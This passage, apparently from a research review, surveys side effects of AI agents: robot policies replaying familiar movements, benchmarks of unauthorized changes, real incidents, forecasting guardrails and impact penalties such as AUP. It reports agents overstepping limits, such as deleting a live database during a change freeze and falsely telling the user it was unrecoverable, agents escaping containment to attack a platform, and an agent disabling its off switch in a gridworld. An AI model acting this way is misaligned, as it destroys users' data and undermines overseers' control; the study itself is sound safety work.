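An agent can also repeat a past case that training has stored in its weights, without using a separate memory. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied two models that control robot arms, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Both learned from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When told to put a plate on a cabinet, π0.5 could instead pick up a bowl, as in a familiar demonstration, and place it on the cabinet without fumbling.

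Both models performed well after changes that left the old movement correct, such as a reworded instruction or an object with a new appearance. They performed much worse when the change required a different movement. In 381 tests designed to show what π0.5 did instead, 69 percent of its attempts followed a familiar behavior, 27 percent at least roughly met the new requirement, and 4 percent were incoherent. Excluding tests where the familiar behavior might still have been right, it accounted for 87 percent of attempts.

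The arm adapted its stored movements rather than blindly repeating them. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it. But in all nine tests where they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm went to whichever object was now roughly where the target used to be. It adapted the wrong case skillfully, so someone watching the smooth grasp would have no reason to suspect a problem until they saw which object the robot was holding.

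To test whether the model's internal state was selecting the behavior, the researchers replaced that state during a task with one from a different task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The arm never completed the other task, so the experiment shows that the state affects which object the arm moves toward, but not that the state stores a whole movement.

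Showing the robot scenes where the same instruction required different movements helped, while more demonstrations of the same kind didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues used a real arm to compare training on 400 demonstrations in one layout with training on 400 spread over four layouts. When the target was in a position the robot had never seen, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and 30 of 40 after training on four. Training on pairs of contrasting demonstrations raised this to 35.

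A forty-first harmless deletion would likewise teach the server agent very little. It would learn more from cases involving two directories with similar names, only one of which is safe to delete. But someone has to know which contrasts to include. In simulation, training on contrasting scenes almost stopped the robot from carrying the bowl to its old destination when the instruction named a new one. The robot still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object, because every instruction in that part of its training had involved a bowl.

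### When the usual tool stops working

An agent that starts from the wrong precedent may still notice that something is wrong. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked out how quickly it should abandon that precedent. In their text game, a key normally opens a chest 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and a hammer does, but a failed attempt with the key looks the same in both kinds of game.

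After k failures, an ideal learner's belief that the lock has changed is:

π(k) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

The belief π starts at 5 percent and rises to 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. If the player has only one attempt left, the hammer works with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π), so the hammer is better once π passes 44 percent. The ideal player tries the key twice and then uses the hammer.

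The researchers trained small language models on 9 million games by a player whose rate of switching tools matched these beliefs. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, then made their choices more decisive, changing these rates to 10 and 77 percent.

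But reinforcement learning had the opposite effect when the original games rarely showed anyone switching in time. If the hammer appeared in no more than 1 in 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. The models kept earning rewards with the key, and their small chance of trying the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch. Whether a run learned depended on how many groups of practice attempts included at least one success with the hammer. About 35 such groups gave even odds of learning.

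This suggests that training can remove a rare precaution against side effects. If an agent seldom checks which programs use a directory before deleting it, and the check seldom changes whether the agent earns a reward, training will mostly reinforce deleting without checking.

The ideal learner also has advantages that the server agent lacks. It knows that locks sometimes change, how often they change, and which other tool might work. Its failures are harmless and immediately visible, so it can safely fail twice before it becomes suspicious, whereas the server agent can stop billing by deleting rates-cache once.

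### Limiting a lesson by the evidence behind it

A more cautious agent could refuse to use a lesson until enough evidence supports it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does this for guardrails, which are programs that decide whether to allow or refuse an agent's actions. When users report a wrong decision, LiSA turns the report into a general lesson, then counts the cases that support the lesson (s) and those that contradict it (c).

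To estimate a lesson's reliability, LiSA starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the counts, which gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. Its confidence in the lesson is a low point on that distribution. If the designers choose the 5 percent point, there is a 95 percent chance that the lesson's reliability is higher. One supporting case then gives a confidence of 0.22, and forty give 0.93. LiSA doesn't use the success rate, s ÷ (s + c), because a lesson that was right in its only case would score 100 percent. The guardrail receives a general lesson only if LiSA's confidence in it passes a threshold.

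When similar cases have had different correct answers, LiSA also writes narrower lessons, which the guardrail receives regardless of their confidence. If LiSA finds no suitable lesson of either kind, the original guardrail decides alone.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on decisions about privacy and harmful requests, using a score of up to 1 that gives equal weight to both possible answers. The original guardrail scored 0.818 and LiSA scored 0.962. Most of LiSA's advantage over a system with only general lessons came from its narrower lessons. The confidence threshold mattered more when reports were unreliable. With 20 percent of the reports wrong, LiSA scored 0.917, but it scored 0.883 when it used the plain success rate and 0.854 with no threshold.

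The threshold is therefore a good defense against lessons with little evidence behind them. Whether it would also detect a novel action is a separate matter, because the confidence score depends only on s and c. It contains nothing about how far the present case is from the ones that supplied the evidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the server agent would get these results:

| Proposed action | Lesson it retrieves | Confidence | Result |
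|---|---|---|---|
| Delete another browser cache | Caches are safe to delete (40 cases) | 0.93 | Uses the lesson, correctly |
| Delete a second folder of old installers | Old installers are safe to delete (1 case) | 0.22 | Ignores a correct lesson |
| Delete rates-cache | Caches are safe to delete (40 cases) | 0.93 | Uses the lesson and stops billing |
| Switch on deduplication | None | None | Leaves the decision to the original guardrail |

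The installers are familiar, but the agent has little data about them. It has plenty of data about caches, but all of it comes from directories that differ from rates-cache in the one respect that matters. Even after the outage, with forty supporting cases and one contradiction, confidence in the lesson about caches would fall only to 0.89. That would still pass the threshold, unless the designers gave disastrous mistakes more weight than minor ones. A narrower lesson about rates-cache might help, but LiSA writes those only where both answers have reasonable support.

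Requiring a minimum similarity would solve part of the problem. One of the systems that Wang and colleagues tested ignored stored skills whose embedding similarity to the task was below 0.30. Such a cut-off would catch deduplication, but it would miss a close, misleading match like rates-cache, just as it would miss activity cliffs.

### What counts as success

Nearly all these studies measured whether agents completed their tasks. Memento had to find the right answer, and the health-records agent had to write code that produced the right answer. In the simulated household, an agent that emptied every cabinet before heating an egg would score the same as one that left the kitchen tidy, provided both finished in time. The robot experiments come closer to measuring side effects, because moving the bowl is a change nobody asked for, but the researchers studied which action the robot chose, not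 whether it could predict the consequences. LiSA assesses whether actions are acceptable, but it outputs only "allow" or "refuse" and doesn't predict what would happen.

Better task performance could reduce side effects, since a competent agent makes fewer mistakes. It could also increase them if the agent gets better at repeating harmful shortcuts. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

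The agent's memory has the same gap. If the server agent checks only free disk space, it will store the deletion of rates-cache as a success, a strict reviewer who checks the same measure will approve the record, and Memento's learned retrieval will become more likely to select it. The agent could instead compare the whole server before and after each action and store every difference, but billing reads its tables only hourly, so a check five minutes after the deletion would probably find everything working. Someone would have to correct the record after the outage, and until then the agent would be learning from forty-one deletions recorded as harmless.

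## Side effects in agent tests and incidents, and attempts to forecast them

Most tests of AI agents, like the experiments on case memories, check only whether the agent finished its task. A few recent benchmarks also check what else it changed.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, an agent test with 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user authorized. A program finds every change the agent made, excludes the authorized ones and a few bookkeeping changes, and counts the rest as "collateral damage". For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, and it cancels that meeting and then the whole series, it has completed the task, but the second cancellation counts as collateral damage.

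Eleven models attempted each task once. They reached the goal in 89.2 percent of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of damage, 5.5 percent, and Qwen 3.5 Plus the highest, 25.9 percent, although Qwen completed slightly more tasks. The rate also depended on the kind of trap in the task:

| Trap | Example | Runs with an unauthorized change |
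|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The user asks the agent to forward an email from Alice, and two of her emails fit the description | 38.8% |
| Overreach | The agent replies to a customer as asked, then also comments on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | An older email, or one from another sender, resembles the one the user means | 7.8% |
| Cascade | The agent moves a meeting and sends outside partners invitations that nobody requested | 6.5% |

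The last three kinds averaged 8.4 percent. The 38.8 percent for ambiguous tasks includes some correct guesses, because the program counted any change the agent made before asking the user. But the models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. SABench measures whether the agent had permission, not how much harm it did, so a stray comment on an internal ticket counts as much as a confidential email sent to the wrong customer.

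Damage was about twice as common when the target was connected to other items. The rate was 22.1 percent for items in a series, thread or group of linked tickets, compared with 9.4 percent for isolated items.

### Tasks chosen because they cause harm

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, tested coding agents with two hidden programs for each task. One checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and the other inspects the files afterwards for one particular harm. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text again when the user reruns it. One solution was to empty the source file after copying it. This passes the first check but destroys the contents of a file that nobody asked the agent to change.

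Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95.1 percent of the 150 tasks, but only 37.0 percent without the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of safe completion, at 44.7 percent.

The researchers searched for tasks that would trigger harm, so these figures don't show that coding agents do harm in more than half of ordinary tasks. A language model slightly reworded an existing task, usually making it vaguer or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for the harm it predicted. If an agent completed the task without that harm, the model tried another wording, up to five in all. The first wording produced harm in 16 or 21 percent of searches, depending on which model did the rewording. With up to five wordings, those figures rose to 64 and 71 percent. The benchmark does show that tasks found to trigger harm in weaker models also trigger it in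 stronger ones, since all four tested models were stronger than those used in the search.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that closely resembles the deletion of rates-cache. A user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files, of which two are trash and two belong to the project. The fifth, .env.old, looks like an outdated settings file but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted .env.old.

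Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch. Without that statement, it overstepped in 17.1 percent of runs on the same scenarios. An agent told it may delete only the two trash files doesn't have to predict what deleting the fifth file would do. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs, depending on the underlying model, while three products that are more permissive did so in 5.4 to 27.7 percent.

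### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, an online programming platform, deleted a live production database. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), this reportedly happened during a change freeze and after repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent told the user that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded, according to the security company Adversa AI. Replit soon began offering separate databases for development and live use. Developers routinely wipe test databases, so the action was probably familiar and the damage came from applying it to a live one.

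Several agents have deleted a user's home directory, which holds most of that person's files and is written as `~` on Mac and Linux. Willison (2025) quotes a command from Claude Code, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deletes three project directories and then the home directory. When the user later showed Claude the log, it identified the mistake, so the model had the information needed to predict what the command would do.

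Other agents have deleted home directories in different ways. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case where Claude Code accidentally created a directory named `~` and then tried to delete it, but the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, replaced `~` with the location of the real home directory. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of deletions by GPT-5.6. Most commonly, according to Sottiaux, the model tried to point HOME, the variable that stores the home directory's location, to a temporary directory and then deleted the real one by mistake. The users had typically given it full access without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an agent mistook the home directory for a temporary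 backup.

An agent can also identify the right object but miss its connection to other data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the cause was the agent's handling of junctions, links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another. A deletion that follows such a link removes the original files. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, along with its backup, which was on the same storage volume.

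In one incident, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed files through a combination of familiar steps. It tried to create a folder, misread the failure as a success, and tried to move a set of files into it. Adversa AI explains that on Windows, moving a file to a nonexistent location renames it instead. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before, so only the last survived.

### How novel were these actions?

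Of these eight kinds of incident, five involved a familiar action applied to an object the agent didn't mean to touch or had no permission to touch. Two involved a familiar action in unfamiliar circumstances, and one involved a new combination of familiar steps. None involved an action with no relevantly similar precedent, such as switching on deduplication for the first time.

Eight publicized incidents are a poor sample, but SABench gives similar results. Its percentages imply that, of 337 harmful runs, about 192 were on ambiguous tasks and 44 on tasks with a misleading target. About 70 percent of the harmful runs therefore came from tasks where the difficulty was identifying the right object. VeriHarm-Bench provides weaker support. 58 percent of its tasks involve files or other targets outside the scope of the request, but that figure partly reflects the instructions from Chen and colleagues,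 who told the model that wrote the tasks to prefer harms such as wrong paths and destructive deletions.

Choosing the wrong object is mostly a failure of mapping. The agent has plenty of experience with deletions and correctly infers that deleting trash does no harm, but its target isn't the trash. Printing the target's full location and listing its contents before deleting it would probably have prevented most of the home-directory deletions, without any forecast of their consequences. This check wouldn't help with deduplication, where the agent can identify the right disk and still not know what the feature will do.

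Other incidents weren't failures of prediction. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) lists a coordinated attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents had escaped containment, and better forecasts might only have made their attack more effective.

### What a registry can hold

Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate reports of incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrations involving agents, then merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and labels for details such as how much autonomy the system had, what triggered the event and whether anyone was actually harmed. No label indicates whether the agent, or anyone else, had done something similar before.

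The registry contains 92 safety failures in which nobody was attacking the system, whereas all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a well-known security benchmark, involve an attacker. Testers can therefore use the registry to find kinds of accident they have left out. But 87 of the 92 failures did real harm, so the registry has very few near misses, which an agent could learn from without any harm being done.

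Kumar and colleagues warn that their records can't be used to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many times agents acted without incident. This matters especially for novel actions, which are rare. Suppose agents make a million familiar deletions, of which 100 end in disaster, and take 500 novel actions, of which 5 do. In a complete registry, 95 percent of the disasters would come from familiar actions, even though each novel action was 100 times as likely to cause one.

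A registry also contains only incidents that have already happened. An agent that had read about the directory named `~` might handle the next such directory correctly, but it couldn't learn from the registry about the first harmful use of a new feature. The registry will probably also miss harms that people notice late or never trace to an agent.

Public records also rarely show why a forecast went wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an agent whose unintended changes to a user's system left the computer unusable. An investigator would need the agent's activity log and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before acting) to find out whether the agent had no experience of such changes or had misapplied its experience. Incident databases usually leave out logs and chains of thought because they may be sensitive. Ezell and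 colleagues want developers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

An agent with no relevant past case to learn from could try to predict an action's effects before taking it. This requires a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and a proposed action. A language model can act as a world model by taking a description of the situation and the action and describing the likely result.

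Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether such forecasts prevent harm. They compared three arrangements:

- No forecast: the agent acts on its own judgment.
- Advice: the agent may ask a world model about a proposed action, and is free to ignore the answer.
- Gate: the world model checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent then proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

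Four models acted as agents in two simulated environments, one for office work and one for household chores. In the main comparison, the same model both acted and forecast. The office score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent oversteps limits on its tools, files or information. The household score is the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the chore and demonstrably met the safety requirements.

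| Acting model | Office safety: no forecast | Advice | Gate | Safe chores: no forecast | Advice | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

In the office, the gate made all four models safer, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but some completed less of their work. Completion fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 points for GPT-5.6-Terra, while Gemini's did not fall. With the gate, the models also processed more than six times as much text on average. In the household, the gate helped only Gemini, and the other three models safely finished fewer chores than without it.

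Forecasts helped little in either environment. The agents requested them in 25 to 47 percent of office runs and at most 16 percent of household runs. In the office, they usually changed their next action after a forecast, but no more than 20 percent of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Sometimes an agent went ahead without further checks, apparently because the forecast had predicted no risk. Qwen's office safety still fell when a different model made the forecasts, by 5.9 points with Gemini-3.7-Flash and 4.8 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

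### How good the forecasts were

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately. They gave seven models partial recordings of earlier runs and asked whether the next action would break a safety rule. They then asked about later actions, up to the sixth in the office and the third in the household. Several models missed many more of the risky actions when forecasting beyond the next one. The decline was uneven, and Qwen-AgentWorld still identified later risky actions fairly well when it made its forecasts directly.

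Overall accuracy can hide this weakness. If 10 of 100 actions are risky, a model that never warns is 90 percent accurate but misses all 10.

For a later action, a model has to guess both what the agent will do and whether that will break a rule. The decline therefore doesn't directly measure how well models foresee the delayed effects of a single action. For example, after the server agent deletes rates-cache, its next five actions may all be harmless even though the deletion will cause damage later.

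*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a small neural network trained to predict risk. The network intervened before the first dangerous action in 96.3 percent of the unsafe long runs, and each check took about 25 milliseconds. In a live test with agents, it reached a safety rate of 72.9 percent and kept 90.4 percent of the agents' usefulness, the best balance of the guardrails compared. It learned from past runs with each step labeled as dangerous or not, so it too predicts from past cases. The reported figures don't separate familiar dangers from new ones.

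### Safer with the wrong forecast

Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation in each forecast with irrelevant text, using Qwen and the gate in the office environment. If forecasts make an agent safer by telling it about consequences, this should have removed the benefit. Instead, the safety score rose by 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5.

In four of their five alterations, including that one, the gate still received the original verdict on whether the action was risky. It could block dangerous actions as before, but the agent didn't find out why. These results suggest that the explanation contributed little to safety but helped the agent find another way to finish its work, though they don't show that the verdicts were useless.

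The fifth alteration also reversed the verdict, so the gate blocked actions that the model classified as safe and allowed those it classified as risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7. Because most ordinary steps are safe, the agent could do very little and so broke few rules. A high safety score alone therefore doesn't show that a guardrail works well.

The researchers also replaced the forecast with the actual result of each proposed action, obtained by running it in a separate copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and task completion was 78.3, slightly lower. Accurate information about one action didn't stop the agent from breaking rules later. The reported results also covered only what the available safety checks tested for.

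### What a model learns from its own forecast

A model that makes its own forecasts can draw only on what it already knows. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested whether this makes such forecasts pointless. They used a text game in which an agent finds, cleans, heats and moves household objects. At each of 1,590 decision points, a model rated four actions, one of them impossible in the current situation. A planning program worked out which action was best.

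The researchers changed only the note attached to each action. The table shows how often the model gave the highest rating to a best action:

| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| The model's own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its forecasts, shuffled among the four actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| What would actually happen | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

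The notes affected the models' performance, since shuffled forecasts made it worse and true ones made it better, but the models' own forecasts made almost no difference. Llama predicted that 86 percent of the impossible actions would work. The two larger models made that mistake only about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they identified were mostly ones they would have rated last anyway.

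Forecasts written by a more knowledgeable model did help. With Qwen's forecasts, Llama chose correctly 5.0 points more often than with no notes.

The results were different over whole games. Qwen won 81.3 percent of 134 games without notes, 90.3 percent with its own forecasts and 88.8 percent with true ones. Yet when it followed a forecast that an object would be in some new place, the object was there only 32 percent of the time. To find out how such poor forecasts could help, Chen and Chen tried reminders, which only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place. These raised the success rate to 87.3 percent, two-thirds of the improvement from Qwen's own forecasts. By the middle of a game, the agent has a long history to search, and a note puts the relevant part next to the choice. Gemma also gained from its own forecasts, but reminders gave it only a small improvement that could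 have been due to chance.

A forecast could help the server agent in the same way. If the agent had read the billing service's settings 300 steps earlier, writing down what would happen to rates-cache might remind it of the tax tables. If it had never seen those settings, it would probably forecast only that the disk gains 60 gigabytes.

### Exact simulators that agents rarely use

An accurate world model would give an agent information it lacks, if the agent consulted it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, illustrate the need for foresight with a robot that opens a window to let out smoke. The wind then blows loose papers into a spill and spreads the mess. The researchers let nine models simulate actions before taking them, in four tasks that included navigating a building and pushing boxes to marked squares. The simulator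 was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

Most models, except the GPT-5 family, did worse on average when they had the simulator. Some used it in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Agents misused about 15 percent of the predictions they received. They sent the simulator unhelpful queries, misread the results, or failed to act on them consistently. Within the GPT family, larger models used it less than smaller ones, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgment.

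These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may use simulators better. But getting models to request forecasts is still a problem. In Zhao and colleagues' more recent experiment, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested one in the household tasks.

### Did any of the forecasting studies vary novelty?

None of Zhao and colleagues, Chen and Chen, or Qian and colleagues compared forecasts for actions similar to past ones with forecasts for novel actions. The closest is Chen and Chen's separate analysis of 572 decisions where the best action was to visit or open a place the agent hadn't yet seen. True information about the outcome raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points. The models' own forecasts changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points, so they added little where the agent most needed information. But opening a new cupboard is still a familiar action, because the agent can predict that the door will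 open, even if it can't predict whether there is a mug inside.

Zhao and colleagues gave the forecaster the rules for the task, rules extracted from a separate set of training tasks, or, in the household setting, only general safety advice. In the household setting, models were especially likely to miss risks when they had only the extracted rules or the general advice. This suggests that forecasts get worse when the forecaster has to rely on lessons from elsewhere, though the actions were no more novel in those conditions.

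A direct test would give an agent a fixed record of past actions, then ask it to predict every effect of new actions that are less and less similar to the recorded ones. The test would have to include effects that nobody had listed in advance. Otherwise the agent would get a hint about what could go wrong, as the conflict forecasters did when they chose from Green's lists of outcomes.

### Undoing an action instead of predicting it

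Some harm can be avoided without forecasting side effects. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user approves them. It also takes snapshots, so the agent can return to an earlier state if it notices a mistake. Agents corrected their own mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still review and reject the changes in all 11. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with an ordinary system and interrupted the user less.

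This protection works whether or not the agent has done something similar before, which is also the aim of penalties on an agent's impact. It covers only files, so it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Someone also has to notice the side effect before approving the change. On the server, YoloFS would keep the tax tables in place while the deletion of rates-cache awaited approval. Billing would keep reading the tables as usual, so the engineer reviewing the deletion would see no sign that anything depended on them.

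## Measures of impact that do not need a matching past case

With YoloFS, a person decides which of an agent's changes to undo. An impact measure instead builds caution into the agent's goal by penalizing an action for how much it changes the world, or what the agent can still do in it, compared with a baseline. If the server agent is penalized for any large or permanent change, its designers don't have to list "deletes tax tables" among the things to avoid, and the agent doesn't need to recall a deletion that went wrong.

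Researchers developed impact measures for agents trained by reinforcement learning. The designer subtracts the penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The weight β sets how heavily the penalty for side effects counts against the task reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a vase and an omelette. Walking around a vase takes only a little longer than walking through it, so a modest penalty for breaking it makes the agent go around. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, so the agent still makes it. A ban on all irreversible actions would prevent the agent from making the omelette.

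### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. On the server, an agent with this baseline might stop an engineer from retiring an old database.

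The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten his sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can do best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

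*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent that moves a vase is penalized once, when it moves it, and gains nothing by putting it back.

### Measuring the deviation

The designer also has to choose how to measure distance from the baseline. One option, called unreachability, is to check whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

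Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, depends on how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all N possible states x.

Here s is the present state and s′ is the baseline. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, each step multiplies R by a number such as 0.99, so a state ten steps away scores about 0.90.

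Suppose we describe the server by only two facts, whether the tax tables exist and whether the disk has free space. Before the deletion, the agent can reach all four possible states. After it deletes the only copy of the tables, it can reach only the two states without them. If we ignore the number of steps, R has fallen from 1 to 0 for two of the four states, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Deleting an ordinary cache, which its program rebuilds, leaves all four states reachable, so the penalty is 0.

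Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't trying to achieve, and penalizes any change in the agent's ability to achieve them:

penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

score(a) = task reward − λ × penalty(a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from goal i if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards. The weight λ has the same role as β. The division makes the result independent of the units the designer used for the goals.

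Suppose the server agent has two auxiliary goals, issuing invoices and storing backups. Besides deleting rates-cache, it could move the directory to another drive and leave a link in its place, which would slow billing slightly. Freeing the space is worth 1, and λ is 1.

| Action | Task reward | Value for invoices | Value for backups | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
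| Move rates-cache | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 4/10 = 0.6 |
| Delete rates-cache | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 1 − 11/10 = −0.1 |

The agent moves the directory. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, so the extra room for backups counts as an impact, even though making room was the purpose of the task. Turner and colleagues penalized gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that disables its off switch can achieve more goals than if it had let people switch it off, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

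The invoice goal makes this example easy, since a designer who includes it already suspects that billing matters. AUP would be more useful if it worked with goals that nobody had chosen for their relevance.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In Krakovna and colleagues' third test, a box blocks the agent's path. The quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. With discounting, the results were:

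| Measure and baseline | Box | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Pushes the box into the corner | Safe | Safe |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Safe | Safe | Takes the sushi |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Safe | Puts the vase back | Safe |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Attainable utility gave nearly the same pattern as relative reachability.

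Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, including one in which the agent could disable its own off switch. Their full method passed all five, and relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed three. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the box test. The researchers think this works because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one tends to ruin others.

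Gridworlds have at most a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0*, a 2019 paper, introduced a much larger test and said that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them at that scale. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns rewards for building or clearing certain patterns. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green patterns, which do not affect the reward.

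Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to this game with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, then used that number as the goal, without telling the network which cells mattered. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward |
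|---|---|---|
| Build patterns among a few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Clear red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, did less damage than AUP in two of the tasks. But it usually earned no reward when yellow cells appeared at random.

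These agents played the same eight levels in testing as in training. In another experiment, on the easiest task, side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. But even when every game used a new level, every version of AUP did less damage than the unpenalized agent. This is decent evidence that a learned penalty can carry over to new arrangements of familiar things. The rules, cells and available actions stayed the same, so we can learn little from this experiment about an action like switching on deduplication.

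*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language models. It replaces AUP's goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the weight λ as the agent works. If the designer tolerates harm in 5 percent of actions, each harmful action raises λ 19 times as much as each harmless one lowers it. On a coding benchmark and a set of games, harm occurred at close to the chosen rate. But the method guarantees that rate only as a long-run average, and it raises λ only after the agent has taken a harmful action.

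According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in evaluation and less often in training. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a test in which agents working for different teams could do each other favors, some of which harmed an absent team. An explicit penalty for that harm reduced its rate among these "trap" favors from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the agents also granted fewer favors, 70.5 percent of requests instead of 77.5. The researchers had to specify the harm in advance, so the penalty wasn't a general measure of impact.

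### Where the forecast comes from

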